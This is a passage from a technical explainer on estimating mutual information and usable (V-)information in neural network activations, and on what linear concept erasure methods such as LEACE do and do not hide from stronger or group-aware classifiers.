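These choices caused a long dispute about how neural networks learn. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a small network and reported that the mutual information between its input and its hidden layers rose and then fell during training. They called the fall compression and linked it to the network's performance on new data. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) showed that the true value could not have fallen. Because the network had no randomness and its activation function was strictly increasing, the mutual information is infinite for a continuous input. For a finite set of inputs, it stays constant at the entropy of the input for almost all weights. The experiment had 4,096 possible inputs, and as Goldfeld and colleagues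 made the bins smaller, the estimated curves approached a flat line at 12 bits.

During training, the activations of inputs from the same class moved closer together, so more of them shared a bin. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the binned measure tracks this clustering. Their result concerns information about the input, but information about the label is constant for the same reason. If every input has its own activation, $I(X;Z) = I(S;Z)$ whatever the weights.

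$I(X+N;Z)$ is a meaningful quantity when the noise $N$ is part of the system. Goldfeld and colleagues built networks that add Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, so each layer receives only noisy values. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their network made about 50 validation errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.1, then 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5. In such a network, $I(X+N;Z)$ is the true information about $Z$ that reaches the next layer. If a hospital added noise to its activations before sharing them, $I(X+N;Z)$ would likewise measure what a recipient could learn about $Z$. But when a researcher adds noise only to get an estimate, anything else that reads the activations still receives them without noise.

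In a wide layer, even coarse bins can keep almost every input distinct. Goldfeld and colleagues divided each unit's activations in an MNIST network into two bins, below and above zero. The entropy of the binned layers was still close to its maximum for 10,000 images, so nearly every image had its own pattern. With 4,096 coordinates, two bins per coordinate give $2^{4096}$ cells. For any dataset of realistic size, the binned estimate of mutual information in a layer this wide may therefore equal the label's full entropy both before and after an erasure.

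### When the network does the rounding

Computers round every activation as the network runs, so the rounded value is the activation, and later layers receive nothing else. Binning is different when a researcher does it afterwards, because it replaces the activations with coarser values than the network used.

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, used this difference by training networks that rounded their activations to 8 bits during computation. Each layer then had finitely many possible states, so the researchers could count how often each occurred with each label and calculate the mutual information exactly for the dataset. In networks with the tanh activation function, only the last two layers lost a noticeable amount. Networks with 32-bit activations lost almost none between layers. Networks with 4-bit activations lost more, but they also learned the task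 less well.

They repeated the analysis on MNIST with a network that narrowed to only two units. It lost information and reached about 90% accuracy. Networks with a wider bottleneck, or no bottleneck, reached over 95%. In the latter networks, even at 8 bits, information changed only in the last layer and stayed at its maximum in all the others throughout training. These networks were far smaller than a language model, so the same should hold more strongly for a layer with thousands of coordinates. This agrees with von Strauss, whose sample had no collisions at 8 bits.

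Lorenzen and colleagues also varied the number of bins in networks with ordinary precision. With 30 bins and the ReLU activation function, some later layers appeared to contain more label information than earlier ones, which the data processing inequality rules out. Geiger explains that this can happen because a binned layer is not a function of the previous binned layer, even though each layer before binning is a function of the one before it.

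For example, suppose the first layer outputs −0.01 for class 0 and 0.01 for class 1, and the second layer multiplies this by 100. Both layers carry 1 bit about the class. If one bin runs from −0.5 to 0.5, both values in the first layer fall into it, so the binned estimate is 0 bits. Multiplying by 100 moves the values to −1 and 1, which fall into different bins, so the estimate for the second layer is 1 bit.

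An estimate of mutual information can even fall below the amount of information a classifier has already extracted. Geiger cites a study that estimated about 1 bit of label information in the last layer of an MNIST network with an accuracy of 96.93%. Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty about the label can remain at a given error rate. For ten equally common digits, it implies that the layer must contain at least 3.0 bits of label information, so the estimate was at least 2 bits too low.

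### Why no estimator is fully invariant

Better estimators reduce these errors but can't remove the dependence on geometry. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) cites a 2002 result by Holy and Nemenman that no estimator can be invariant under every invertible change of coordinates, although mutual information is.

An estimator that gave the same answer after every smooth invertible map would be useless. In two or more dimensions, such a map can move any finite set of distinct labeled points to any other distinct positions, so it can separate the classes into clusters or mix them thoroughly. The estimator's answer therefore could not depend on where the points are, and would be the same for every dataset with the same number of points in each class.

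Czyż and colleagues measured how much the choice of coordinates affects estimates of mutual information. They started with two-dimensional Gaussian data in which one coordinate had a correlation of 0.8 with a separate variable, so the mutual information between the data and that variable was about 0.74 bits. They then rotated each point around the origin by an angle proportional to its squared distance from the origin, which winds the data into a spiral. This map is invertible, so it doesn't change the true mutual information. But with 10,000 data points, estimates generally got worse as the spiral became tighter. In a related test, estimators based on neural networks were accurate up to about 7 bits on Gaussian data, but already inaccurate at about 3 bits after a spiral map.

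### Invertible encoders and deeper layers

The same problem arises in representation learning, where researchers were training networks to maximise estimates of mutual information. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) cut MNIST images into top and bottom halves and passed each half through its own network. Both networks were invertible for every setting of their weights, so the mutual information between their outputs always equalled that between the two halves, and training could not change it.

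They trained the networks to maximise two standard estimates of mutual information, which are high when another network can tell matching halves from mismatched ones. The estimates rose during training, although the mutual information itself stayed the same. A linear classifier also became better at recognising the digit from the encoded top half than from its raw pixels, where its accuracy was about 85%. They then trained an encoder of the same type to make linear classification as difficult as possible, and accuracy fell well below that of raw pixels, again with no change in mutual information. An invertible encoder also preserves $I(X;Z)$, the mutual information with the digit label, even when it makes the label easier or harder to predict linearly.

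Tschannen and colleagues also tested a network that could be invertible but didn't have to be. They started it as an invertible map and again maximised the estimates of mutual information. The estimates rose as the network became harder to invert, although the true mutual information was already at its maximum at the start and could not rise.

*A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (Lee and Rhee, 2024) tests estimators on images and text whose true mutual information is known. In its simplest image task, a coin flip decides whether two images both show a 0 or both show a 1, and the images are otherwise chosen independently. They share only the digit's identity, so their mutual information is 1 bit. Placing several independent digits in each image gives larger values.

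Lee and Rhee passed such pairs through ResNet-50, a standard image network, and estimated the mutual information between the two images' activations at each layer. The estimates rose with depth, in steps where the layer size changed. Processing each image further can't increase the information the pair shares, so the true values can't rise. The upper layers' estimates were close to the known value for the images, so the lower layers must have had at least that much mutual information, and their estimates were too low. Lee and Rhee suggest this is because lower layers contain more noise and their features distinguish the digits less clearly.

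Not every invertible map disturbs these estimators, though. Lee and Rhee also tested three invertible architectures with random weights, including the one that Tschannen and colleagues had trained, and the estimates remained accurate. The number of dimensions was not a problem in itself either. When they resized images that shared 1 bit of information, most of the estimators stayed within 0.02 bits of the true value at every size from 100 to 10,000 pixels. Adding unrelated background pictures made the estimates drop sharply once the backgrounds were strong enough, even though the true value did not change.

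The same problem affects comparisons between erasers. LEACE and perpendicular projection leave equal mutual information, but they space the activations differently. In the four-point example, LEACE puts the points about 17% further apart along their line. A researcher who added the same amount of noise to both outputs would therefore get a higher value for LEACE, although the mutual information before adding noise is exactly 1 bit in both cases.

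## Usable information: what a limited predictor can extract

Mutual information allows for every possible predictor, including a lookup table with an entry for each text. It can therefore stay at 1 bit after an erasure that leaves linear classifiers no better than a constant guess, and a finite sample can't determine its value without further assumptions. Usable information, or V-information, measures only what predictors from a chosen set can extract. If the set is all linear classifiers, a successful linear eraser reduces it to zero.

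### Predictive families

The theory comes from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). A predictor $f$ takes either an activation $x$ or a null input $\varnothing$, which stands for no activation, and returns a probability for each value of the label. The probability it gives to label $z$ is written $f[x](z)$. A predictive family $\mathcal{V}$ is a set of predictors that meets a condition called optional ignorance. If a predictor in the family outputs a distribution $P$ for some input, the family must also contain a predictor that outputs $P$ for every input, including $\varnothing$.

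Logistic classifiers with an intercept meet this condition. They give $Z=1$ the probability $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)})$, and setting the weight vector $w$ to zero makes them ignore the activation. From here on, "linear classifiers" means this family.

V-entropy is the lowest expected log loss that the family can achieve, without the activation or with it:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} E\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Z)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} E\big[-\log_2 f[X](Z)\big].$$

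The infimum (inf) is the greatest lower bound, which the predictors may approach without reaching. V-information, written $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Z)$, is the first of these two quantities minus the second. It measures how much the activation lowers the best loss the family can achieve.

Without optional ignorance, seeing an activation could make predictions worse. Suppose $Z=1$ with probability 0.9, and the activation is −1 or 1 at random, independently of $Z$. Suppose also that the family can output any constant probability without the activation, but only contains logistic classifiers with no intercept when given the activation. Without the activation, the best prediction is 0.9, and the loss is 0.469 bits. With the activation, the best weight is zero, so the prediction is 0.5 and the loss is 1 bit. The V-information would be −0.531 bits. Xu and colleagues prove that under optional ignorance,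 V-information is never negative and is zero whenever $X$ and $Z$ are independent.

The arrow in $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Z)$ shows the direction of prediction. Mutual information is symmetric, but predicting $Z$ from $X$ can be much easier than predicting $X$ from $Z$. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language-model-style networks on a cellular automaton, a simple rule that repeatedly updates a row of cells. The networks predicted the row eight steps later from the starting row as well as any predictor could, but they predicted the starting row from the later row less well than an unlimited predictor would have.

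### Larger and smaller families

For any predictor $f$, the expected log loss splits into two parts:

$$E\big[-\log_2 f[X](Z)\big] = H(Z \mid X) + E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(Z \mid X)\,\|\,f[X]\big)\big].$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using the probabilities $f[X]$ when the true ones are $P(Z \mid X)$. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two agree. If the family contains all predictors, one of them outputs the true conditional probabilities, so the V-entropy equals the ordinary conditional entropy. The same reasoning without the activation gives $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) = H(Z)$. Usable information for this family therefore equals Shannon's mutual information.

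A smaller family may have no predictor that matches the true probabilities. If it can still express the label frequencies, so that $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) = H(Z)$, then

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Z) = I(X;Z) - \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(Z \mid X)\,\|\,f[X]\big)\big].$$

V-information is then a lower bound on mutual information, and the gap is the smallest divergence any predictor in the family can achieve. Adding predictors to such a family can only raise V-information.

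V-information can exceed the label's entropy if the classifiers can't output the label frequencies. For one of their theorems, Ravfogel and colleagues use classifiers that can output only two probabilities, $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Suppose $\delta = 0.1$ and a linear rule perfectly separates two equally common classes. Without the activation, a classifier can't output 0.5, so it must assign 0.9 to one class and 0.1 to the other, for an average loss of 1.737 bits. With the activation, it can always assign 0.9 to the correct class, for a loss of 0.152 bits. The V-information is the difference, 1.585 bits, although the label has only 1 bit of entropy. Logistic classifiers with an intercept avoid this problem because they can output any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

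V-information can also differ between cases with equal mutual information. Xu and colleagues generated videos of moving digits in which each frame determined the others, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information. They measured how well PixelCNN++, a neural network that predicts images pixel by pixel, could predict one frame from another. The resulting V-information was enough to recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

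### Encryption and the data processing inequality

Suppose $X$ is an encrypted message and $Z$ is some property of the original text, such as its topic. Xu and colleagues use RSA, an encryption scheme in which anyone may know the key for encrypting. With unlimited computation, an observer who knows this key can work out the text from the encrypted message, so both have the same mutual information with $Z$. But a program that classifies ordinary text can do almost nothing with the encrypted version. If $t$ is the decryption function and $\mathcal{V}$ is a family of such programs, then

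$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(X) \to Z) \;>\; I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Z) \approx 0.$$

Decryption has increased the usable information. The data processing inequality says that this can't happen to mutual information, so it fails for V-information.

Finzi and colleagues note that Xu and colleagues don't explicitly prove this failure, but a small example does. The label $Z$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and a random sign $K$ serves as the key. The activation is the pair $(K, KZ)$, which gives the four points from the earlier example with one cluster in each quadrant. Both classes have mean zero, so linear classifiers extract 0 bits. Multiplying the two coordinates gives $K \cdot KZ = Z$, because $K^2 = 1$. A linear classifier given this product extracts the full bit. The mutual information is 1 bit before and after the multiplication.

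The proof of the data processing inequality relied on the fact that someone who has $X$ can compute $f(X)$ for themselves. Linear classifiers can't multiply two coordinates, so for them this step fails. For some maps it still works. Suppose that whenever $f$ is in the family, the combined predictor that applies $t$ and then $f$ is in the family too. Then any loss that the family can achieve with $t(X)$, it can also achieve with $X$, and

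$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(X) \to Z) \le I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Z).$$

A linear map followed by a linear classifier is another linear classifier, so a linear eraser can't increase the information that linear classifiers extract about any label.

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) says that the encryption result violates the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says that it doesn't, because processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. Both are right about the mathematics, because Shannon's inequality still holds for $I(X;Z)$ but fails when $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ replaces $I$.

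Xu and colleagues consider the failure an advantage. Classifiers predict an image's label much better from the features that an image network computes than from the pixels, even though the features can't have more mutual information with the label than the pixels do. Mutual information is therefore the wrong measure of how useful the features are.

### Linear guardedness as zero usable information

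Ravfogel and colleagues say that an eraser $\varepsilon$-guards the activations if the V-information that remains is below $\varepsilon$. *LEACE* shows that its own definition of guardedness, restricted to log loss, is the case of exactly zero. The best log loss of a constant guess is the V-entropy $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$, so saying that no linear classifier beats the best constant guess is the same as saying that

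$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(r(X) \to Z) = 0,$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the family of linear classifiers. By the equal-means theorem, this holds exactly when the class means are equal. It then follows that linear predictors are useless under every other convex loss too.

A small positive $\varepsilon$ allows the means to differ slightly. For two equally common Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the true log odds are linear, so linear classifiers extract all the mutual information. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 bits, the means can be about 0.24 standard deviations apart, and the best classifier is then right about 55% of the time.

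In the four-point example from the discussion of deleted directions, class 0 contains (0, 0) and (1, 2), and class 1 contains (3, 0.5) and (4, 1.5). Before erasure, a linear classifier can use the score $w(x_1 - 2)$, which is negative for class 0 and positive for class 1. It extracts 0.68 bits with $w = 1$ and 0.995 bits with $w = 5$. No finite weight reaches 1 bit, but the V-information is exactly 1 bit because its definition uses an infimum.

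After erasure, only the second coordinate, $y$, distinguishes the classes. Its mean is 1 in both classes, so linear classifiers now extract 0 bits. A quadratic classifier, whose score can also contain squares and products of coordinates, can use $(y-1)^2$, which is 1 for both points in class 0 and 0.25 for both points in class 1. A threshold between these values separates the classes, so the V-information for quadratic classifiers is still 1 bit.

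Linear classifiers can also be limited to only part of the information before erasure. If we add a third coordinate to the encryption example, a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time, linear classifiers can use the copy, which provides 0.531 bits, but not the other two coordinates. LEACE replaces the copy with its mean and leaves the other two coordinates unchanged, because the class means differ only in the copy and the three coordinates are uncorrelated.

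| Predictors allowed | Four points, before erasure | Four points, after | Key and noisy copy, before | Key and noisy copy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.531 bits | 0 bits |
| Quadratic | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| All | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Zero usable information for one family is therefore compatible with the maximum for another. Xu and colleagues found a milder version of this with trained networks. On three datasets common in fairness research, they trained features to hide a sensitive attribute from one type of neural network, then let other types try to predict it. The features usually hid the attribute best from the type they had been trained against, and the others extracted more. (Ravfogel and colleagues show that even the outputs of a linear classifier with several classes can reveal a linearly erased label.)

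### Which maps a linear classifier can undo

Mutual information stays the same under every invertible map. For linear classifiers, V-information stays the same under invertible affine maps, those of the form $x \mapsto Ax + c$ with an invertible matrix $A$. A classifier with weights $w$ on the new activations has the score

$$w\cdot(Ax + c) + b = (A^{\top}w)\cdot x + (w\cdot c + b),$$

so a classifier on the old activations can produce the same score with weights $A^{\top}w$ and a different intercept. Since $A$ is invertible, the translation also works in the other direction.

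The same argument applies to two projections with the same kernel, because a linear map turns each output into the other. LEACE and perpendicular projection therefore leave equal amounts of linearly usable information about every label. An eraser that deletes more than $\delta$ leaves the same amount or less, because its output is an affine function of LEACE's output. So if someone erases gender and then refits a linear classifier to predict profession, no other successful linear eraser leaves more linearly usable information about profession than LEACE does.

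A nonlinear map, by contrast, can create linearly usable information even if it is invertible. In the four-point example after perpendicular projection, replacing $y$ with its cube gives the values 0 and 8 in class 0, and 0.125 and 3.375 in class 1. The class means are now 4 and 1.75, and linear classifiers can extract about 0.09 bits, up from zero. Later layers of a network also apply nonlinear maps, so a label can become linearly usable again after erasure at one layer.

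The similarity of two representations also depends on which maps one allows. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, measured how much of the variation in one network layer a map from another layer could explain. They first allowed only rotations and reflections, then also a change of overall scale, and finally all affine maps. Over 12,459 comparisons between layers of image networks, similarity rose each time they enlarged the set of maps. Some layers that looked different under rotations and reflections alone were nearly identical under affine maps.

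### Bounded weights

Shrinking activations is an invertible affine map, so it hides nothing from linear classifiers with unlimited weights. A limit on the weights changes this.

In the two-point example, class 0 is at (0, 0) and class 1 is at (1, 1). If weight vectors can have length at most 10, the best linear classifier extracts 0.999 bits. After we shrink the activations by a factor of 100, the best classifier under the same limit extracts only 0.050 bits, and getting back to 0.999 bits would require a weight vector of length 1,000. The mutual information stays at 1 bit throughout, as does the V-information for linear classifiers with no limit on weight length.

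If the family limits the size of a predictor's weights, even multiplying all activations by 100 can create usable information. The family isn't closed under this scaling, because getting the same output from the original activations may require weights beyond the limit. Penalties on large weights have a similar effect, which is why Holstege and colleagues had to exclude regularisation from their theorem about projections with the same kernel.

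However, even with a limit on the weights, V-information is zero only if the class means are equal. As the derivation of the equal-means theorem showed, if the means differ, a small enough step in the direction of the difference lowers the log loss, and any positive limit on the weights leaves room for such a step. Shrinking therefore never brings V-information to zero, but can reduce it below a positive threshold $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ bits and weight vectors of length at most 10, the two shrunken points above would count as guarded, although their classes are still perfectly separable.

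### How much data an estimate needs

A researcher estimates V-information by finding the best predictors for a sample and computing their average log losses. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how far this estimate can be from the population value. They assume that every log-probability the family can output lies between $-B$ and $B$. Then, for a sample of size $N$ and any $\alpha$ below 0.5, with probability at least $1 - 2\alpha$,

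$$\big|\hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}} - I_{\mathcal{V}}\big| \;\le\; 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{N}}.$$

The term $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity of the family's log-probabilities. Each data point gets a random sign, and each predictor's log-probabilities are multiplied by these signs and averaged over the sample. $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the expected size of the largest average that any predictor in the family can produce. A high value means the family is flexible enough to fit random patterns.

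The guarantee is fairly weak at ordinary sample sizes. Suppose $B$ is 5 bits, so no predictor gives a label a probability below 1/32. For 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.27 bits with 10,000 samples and 0.027 bits with a million. The actual error may be much smaller, since this is an upper bound.

The formula also shows why mutual information has no such guarantee. If the family contains all predictors within the limits on log-probabilities, and the activations in the sample are all different, a predictor can choose its output at each point separately and match almost any pattern of random signs. $\mathfrak{R}_N$ therefore stays near $B/2$ however large the sample is. The bound is then at least about $2B$, which is too large to be useful for a label that carries at most 1 bit. For simpler families, $\mathfrak{R}_N$ typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Xu and colleagues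 derive a bound for linear regression with bounded weights and data that depends on the lengths of the activations but not on their number of coordinates.

Linear classifiers with unlimited weights don't satisfy the assumption about $B$, because they can assign probabilities as close to zero as we like. Limiting the weights and the lengths of the activations fixes this, but then V-information depends on scale. So the theorem doesn't cover the version of linear V-information that is unchanged by every invertible affine map.

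The difference between the sample estimate and the population value matters in wide layers. Suppose we collect 2,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each and assign labels at random, 1,000 to each class. With that many dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any such sample perfectly, so the sample estimate is 1 bit. The population value is 0 because the labels are independent of the activations. If we fit LEACE to the same sample, the sample means of the two classes become equal and the estimate falls from 1 bit to 0.

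The estimate can also be too low. In the earlier Gaussian example with 4,096 coordinates, an eraser fitted to 1,000 activations per class left about 0.37 bits of mutual information in the population. The two classes still had equal covariances, so linear classifiers could use all of it, even though the estimate of usable information on the fitting sample was zero. Ravfogel and colleagues define guardedness on a sample separately from guardedness in the population, and leave bounds on the difference to future work.

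### Why a predictor can fail

A classifier may fail to predict an erased label because its family contains no suitable rule. In the four-point example after erasure, no linear classifier has a lower log loss than the best constant guess, even with perfect knowledge of the distribution and unlimited training time. V-information measures only this kind of failure, because it is defined using the best predictor in the family, whether or not training would find it.

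A family may instead contain a good rule, but with too little data to identify it. A lookup table over all texts can express any relationship between text and label, but a sample gives little evidence about the entries for texts it doesn't contain. Pimentel and colleagues blamed limited training data when their probes did worse with BERT's activations than with simpler word vectors. A classifier in this situation typically has a low loss on its training data and a much higher loss on new data.

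For this reason, Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate V-information on held-out data. They train one model with the input and another with an empty input, then compare their log losses on that data. When they did this with four language models on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the estimates became less reliable as the models overfitted. After ten passes through the training data, the estimates were at their lowest for all four models, while accuracy had dropped only slightly from its peak.

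An accurate classifier can yield a V-information estimate near zero because log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time on a balanced label, but gives the true label a probability of one in a million whenever it is wrong. Its average loss is about 0.997 bits, so the estimate of V-information is only 0.003 bits. If it made the same predictions with 95% confidence, the estimate would be 0.714 bits.

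Training may also fail to find a good rule even with plenty of data. This is rarely a problem for linear classifiers with log loss, because the loss is convex in the weights and so every local minimum is global. Neural networks have no such guarantee. If a network's family contains a rule that fits the training data, but the trained network still has a high loss on those data, then training failed to find that rule. Almudévar and Ortega warn that their estimates are sensitive to optimisation noise.

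As Finzi and colleagues point out, V-entropy limits the computation needed to use a predictor but not the computation needed to find it. Suppose someone encrypts every message with the same key. A short, fast program with the secret decryption key written into it can read them all. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every program that runs fast enough, it contains this one, so the V-information is high even if nobody could feasibly discover the key. Xu and colleagues get a value near zero because their family consists of language-processing functions that can't decrypt. Finzi and colleagues' measure, time-bounded entropy, puts a single limit on the computation for finding and using the predictor, and takes the program's length into account when choosing the best one.

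## What stronger predictors recover after linear erasure

A small neural network trained on activations after linear erasure can often predict a label that a linear classifier can't. In tests on photographs of faces, these networks predicted the erased attributes almost as well as before the erasure.

### Faces and text

He and colleagues used CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of faces labelled with 40 attributes, such as smiling or wearing earrings. They computed activations of 768 numbers with four image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE) and erased one attribute at a time with LEACE. They then trained two classifiers on labelled examples to predict the erased attribute from the erased activations. These were logistic regression and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network with hidden layers of 256 and 64 units. They used photographs of different people for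 fitting the eraser, training the classifiers and testing them.

The score was AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random photograph with the attribute above a random one without it, so chance is 0.5. Logistic regression scored exactly 0.5 on the photographs used to fit LEACE, because LEACE makes the class means equal in that data. The means are not exactly equal in new photographs, so logistic regression scored between 0.538 and 0.554 on those, depending on the encoder. The MLP scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

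To compare edited activations with unedited ones, He and colleagues paired each erased attribute with a second attribute, the task label. They gave the classifiers the task label and compared only photographs that shared it. After LEACE, the scores averaged 0.860 to 0.900 over 85 such pairs. Their margin over chance was 91.5% to 97.3% of the margin before erasure, which implies earlier scores of roughly 0.89 to 0.92.

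For text, *MUtE* compares mostly nonlinear erasers, but also LEACE, by using MLPs to predict the erased concept. The concepts were gender in word vectors and in BERT's activations for biographies, race in activations for tweets, and religion in GPT-4 embeddings of online comments. The paper's own nonlinear eraser outperformed the others, including LEACE, and reduced the MLPs' accuracy to about that of always guessing the most common class, for example 53.2% for gender in the biographies. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* reports that concepts became steadily harder to recover as its projections kept fewer dimensions. LEACE keeps all but one dimension when the label has two values.

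### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

He and colleagues also tested LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task label was pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the label to erase was the presence of a chest tube. About 39% of the images with a pneumothorax show a tube, compared with 1% of the others. The diagnosis alone therefore predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

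The table gives the scores for RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. Chance is 0.5 in every row.

| Information used to predict the tube | Images compared | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | All | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| Activation, with an MLP or logistic regression | All | 0.934 | 0.804 |
| Activation and diagnosis, with an MLP or logistic regression | Same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 |
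| Activation and diagnosis, with logistic regression | Same diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 |

Among patients with the same diagnosis, the classifiers still scored 0.771, so the erased activations reveal something about the tube beyond the diagnosis. Even logistic regression did better than chance within these groups. A hospital that looked only at the whole population might miss this, because the classifiers' score there, 0.804, is below the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also trained separate linear classifiers within each task class, and found that low linear leakage over the whole population didn't generally mean low leakage within the classes.

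### Erased overall, readable within groups

LEACE equalises the means of the two concept classes over the whole population, but the means can still differ among inputs that share a task label. Let $Y$ be the task label and $Z$ the concept label to erase. Suppose each value of $Y$ is equally common, $Z$ equals $Y$ for 80% of inputs, and the activation is the pair $(Y, Z)$. The difference between the means of the two $Z$ classes is $\delta = (0.6, 1)$. LEACE sets the second coordinate to ½ for every input and changes the first as follows.

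| $Y$ | $Z$ | Share of inputs | Activation | First coordinate after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | (0, 0) | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | (0, 1) | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | (1, 0) | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 40% | (1, 1) | 0.7 |

The first coordinate now averages 0.5 in both classes of $Z$, so the activations are linearly guarded. But anyone who knows $Y$ can subtract it from this coordinate and get 0.3 when $Z=0$ and −0.3 when $Z=1$, so a linear classifier predicts $Z$ perfectly within each task group.

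He and colleagues prove that no eraser can avoid this conflict under three conditions. Both labels have two values, and all four combinations occur. The labels are associated, meaning that

$$\beta = P(Y=1 \mid Z=1) - P(Y=1 \mid Z=0)$$

isn't zero. And the erased activations still have different means for the two task labels, so that some linear signal about the task remains. Such activations can't linearly guard $Z$ both over the whole population and within each task group.

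To see why, suppose that within each task group, both classes of $Z$ have the same mean, $m_0$ when $Y=0$ and $m_1$ when $Y=1$. The overall mean for class $z$ is then

$$m_0 + P(Y=1 \mid Z=z)\,(m_1 - m_0).$$

This differs between the two classes by $\beta(m_1 - m_0)$, which isn't zero, so the activations aren't guarded over the whole population. In other words, if the activations reveal the task label and the task label is associated with $Z$, linear classifiers can use that association. An eraser can cancel it only by introducing or keeping an opposite difference within the groups. For any erased activation $r(X)$ that is guarded over the whole population,

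$$\sum_y P(Y=y)\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(r(X), Z \mid Y=y\big) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)\,(m_1 - m_0),$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are now just the means of $r(X)$ in the two task groups.

Full independence doesn't resolve the conflict either. If $r(X)$ is independent of $Z$ but still carries information about a task label $Y$ that is associated with $Z$, it must depend on $Z$ within at least one task group. If $Y$ and $Z$ aren't associated, leakage within groups is possible but not inevitable. For example, suppose $Y$ and $Z$ are independent fair coin flips and the erased activation records only whether they match. Someone who knows $Y$ can then work out $Z$ from the activation, even though the activation by itself carries no information about $Z$. LEACE can also leave linear leakage within groups when the labels are independent, because the difference between the classes of $Z$ may point in one direction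 when $Y=0$ and in another when $Y=1$, and LEACE deletes only one direction.

SPLINCE, an eraser by Holstege and colleagues, preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. When that covariance is nonzero, SPLINCE meets the theorem's last condition by design. On the X-rays, linear classifiers refitted after SPLINCE scored within 0.009 of their LEACE results, which is consistent with the theorem about projections that share a kernel.

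The opposite differences within groups also make the task harder for linear classifiers. After LEACE, a linear classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and it detected treated cases less well than untreated ones. An MLP's AUROC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. He and colleagues therefore built task-conditional LEACE, which deletes up to two directions to equalise the class means within each task group, but gives up guardedness over the whole population. This variant raised the linear classifier's score for pneumothorax back to 0.865. The score for detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis was 0.767, about the same as after LEACE, because neither eraser is designed to stop nonlinear classifiers.

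Some of the linear leakage in the X-ray test comes from fitting the eraser on other patients. To separate this from the effect in the theorem, He and colleagues refitted both erasers on the activations to be released. After LEACE, a logistic classifier given the diagnosis still scored 0.564 for patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 for patients with one. After the task-conditional variant, it scored 0.502 and 0.483.

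### Downstream classifiers with two classes

After erasing a concept, people often train a classifier for another task and expect its predictions not to reveal the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues studied whether linear guardedness justifies this expectation. Let $\hat{Y}$ be a linear classifier's prediction, such as a person's profession, from the erased activations, and let $Z$ be gender, the erased concept.

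They prove a guarantee for the family of linear classifiers that can output only two probabilities, such as 0.1 and 0.9, when $\hat{Y}$ has two possible values. If this family can extract less than $\varepsilon$ bits of usable information about $Z$ from the erased activations, it also extracts less than $\varepsilon$ bits about $Z$ from $\hat{Y}$.

The proof combines two classifiers into one. $\hat{Y}$ depends only on whether a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates is above a threshold. A second classifier that receives only $\hat{Y}$ can assign the two sides of the threshold the same probability or different ones, such as 0.1 and 0.9. A classifier in the family could assign the same probabilities directly from the activation, so using $\hat{Y}$ can't improve the prediction.

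The restriction to two probabilities matters. In an example from the first section, a rare value of 9 kept the two class means equal, so logistic classifiers extracted nothing. Yet checking whether the coordinate was below −0.5 gave the right class 95% of the time, and a downstream classifier that outputs the result of this check reveals 0.76 bits about the class. Classifiers with only two output probabilities can use the same check, so the coordinate isn't guarded against them and the theorem doesn't apply.

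Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a version based on accuracy. Suppose women and men are equally common overall, though not necessarily within each profession, and no linear classifier can predict gender with 52% accuracy or more. Then any linear classifier with two outputs gives each output to women and men at rates that differ by at most 4 percentage points.

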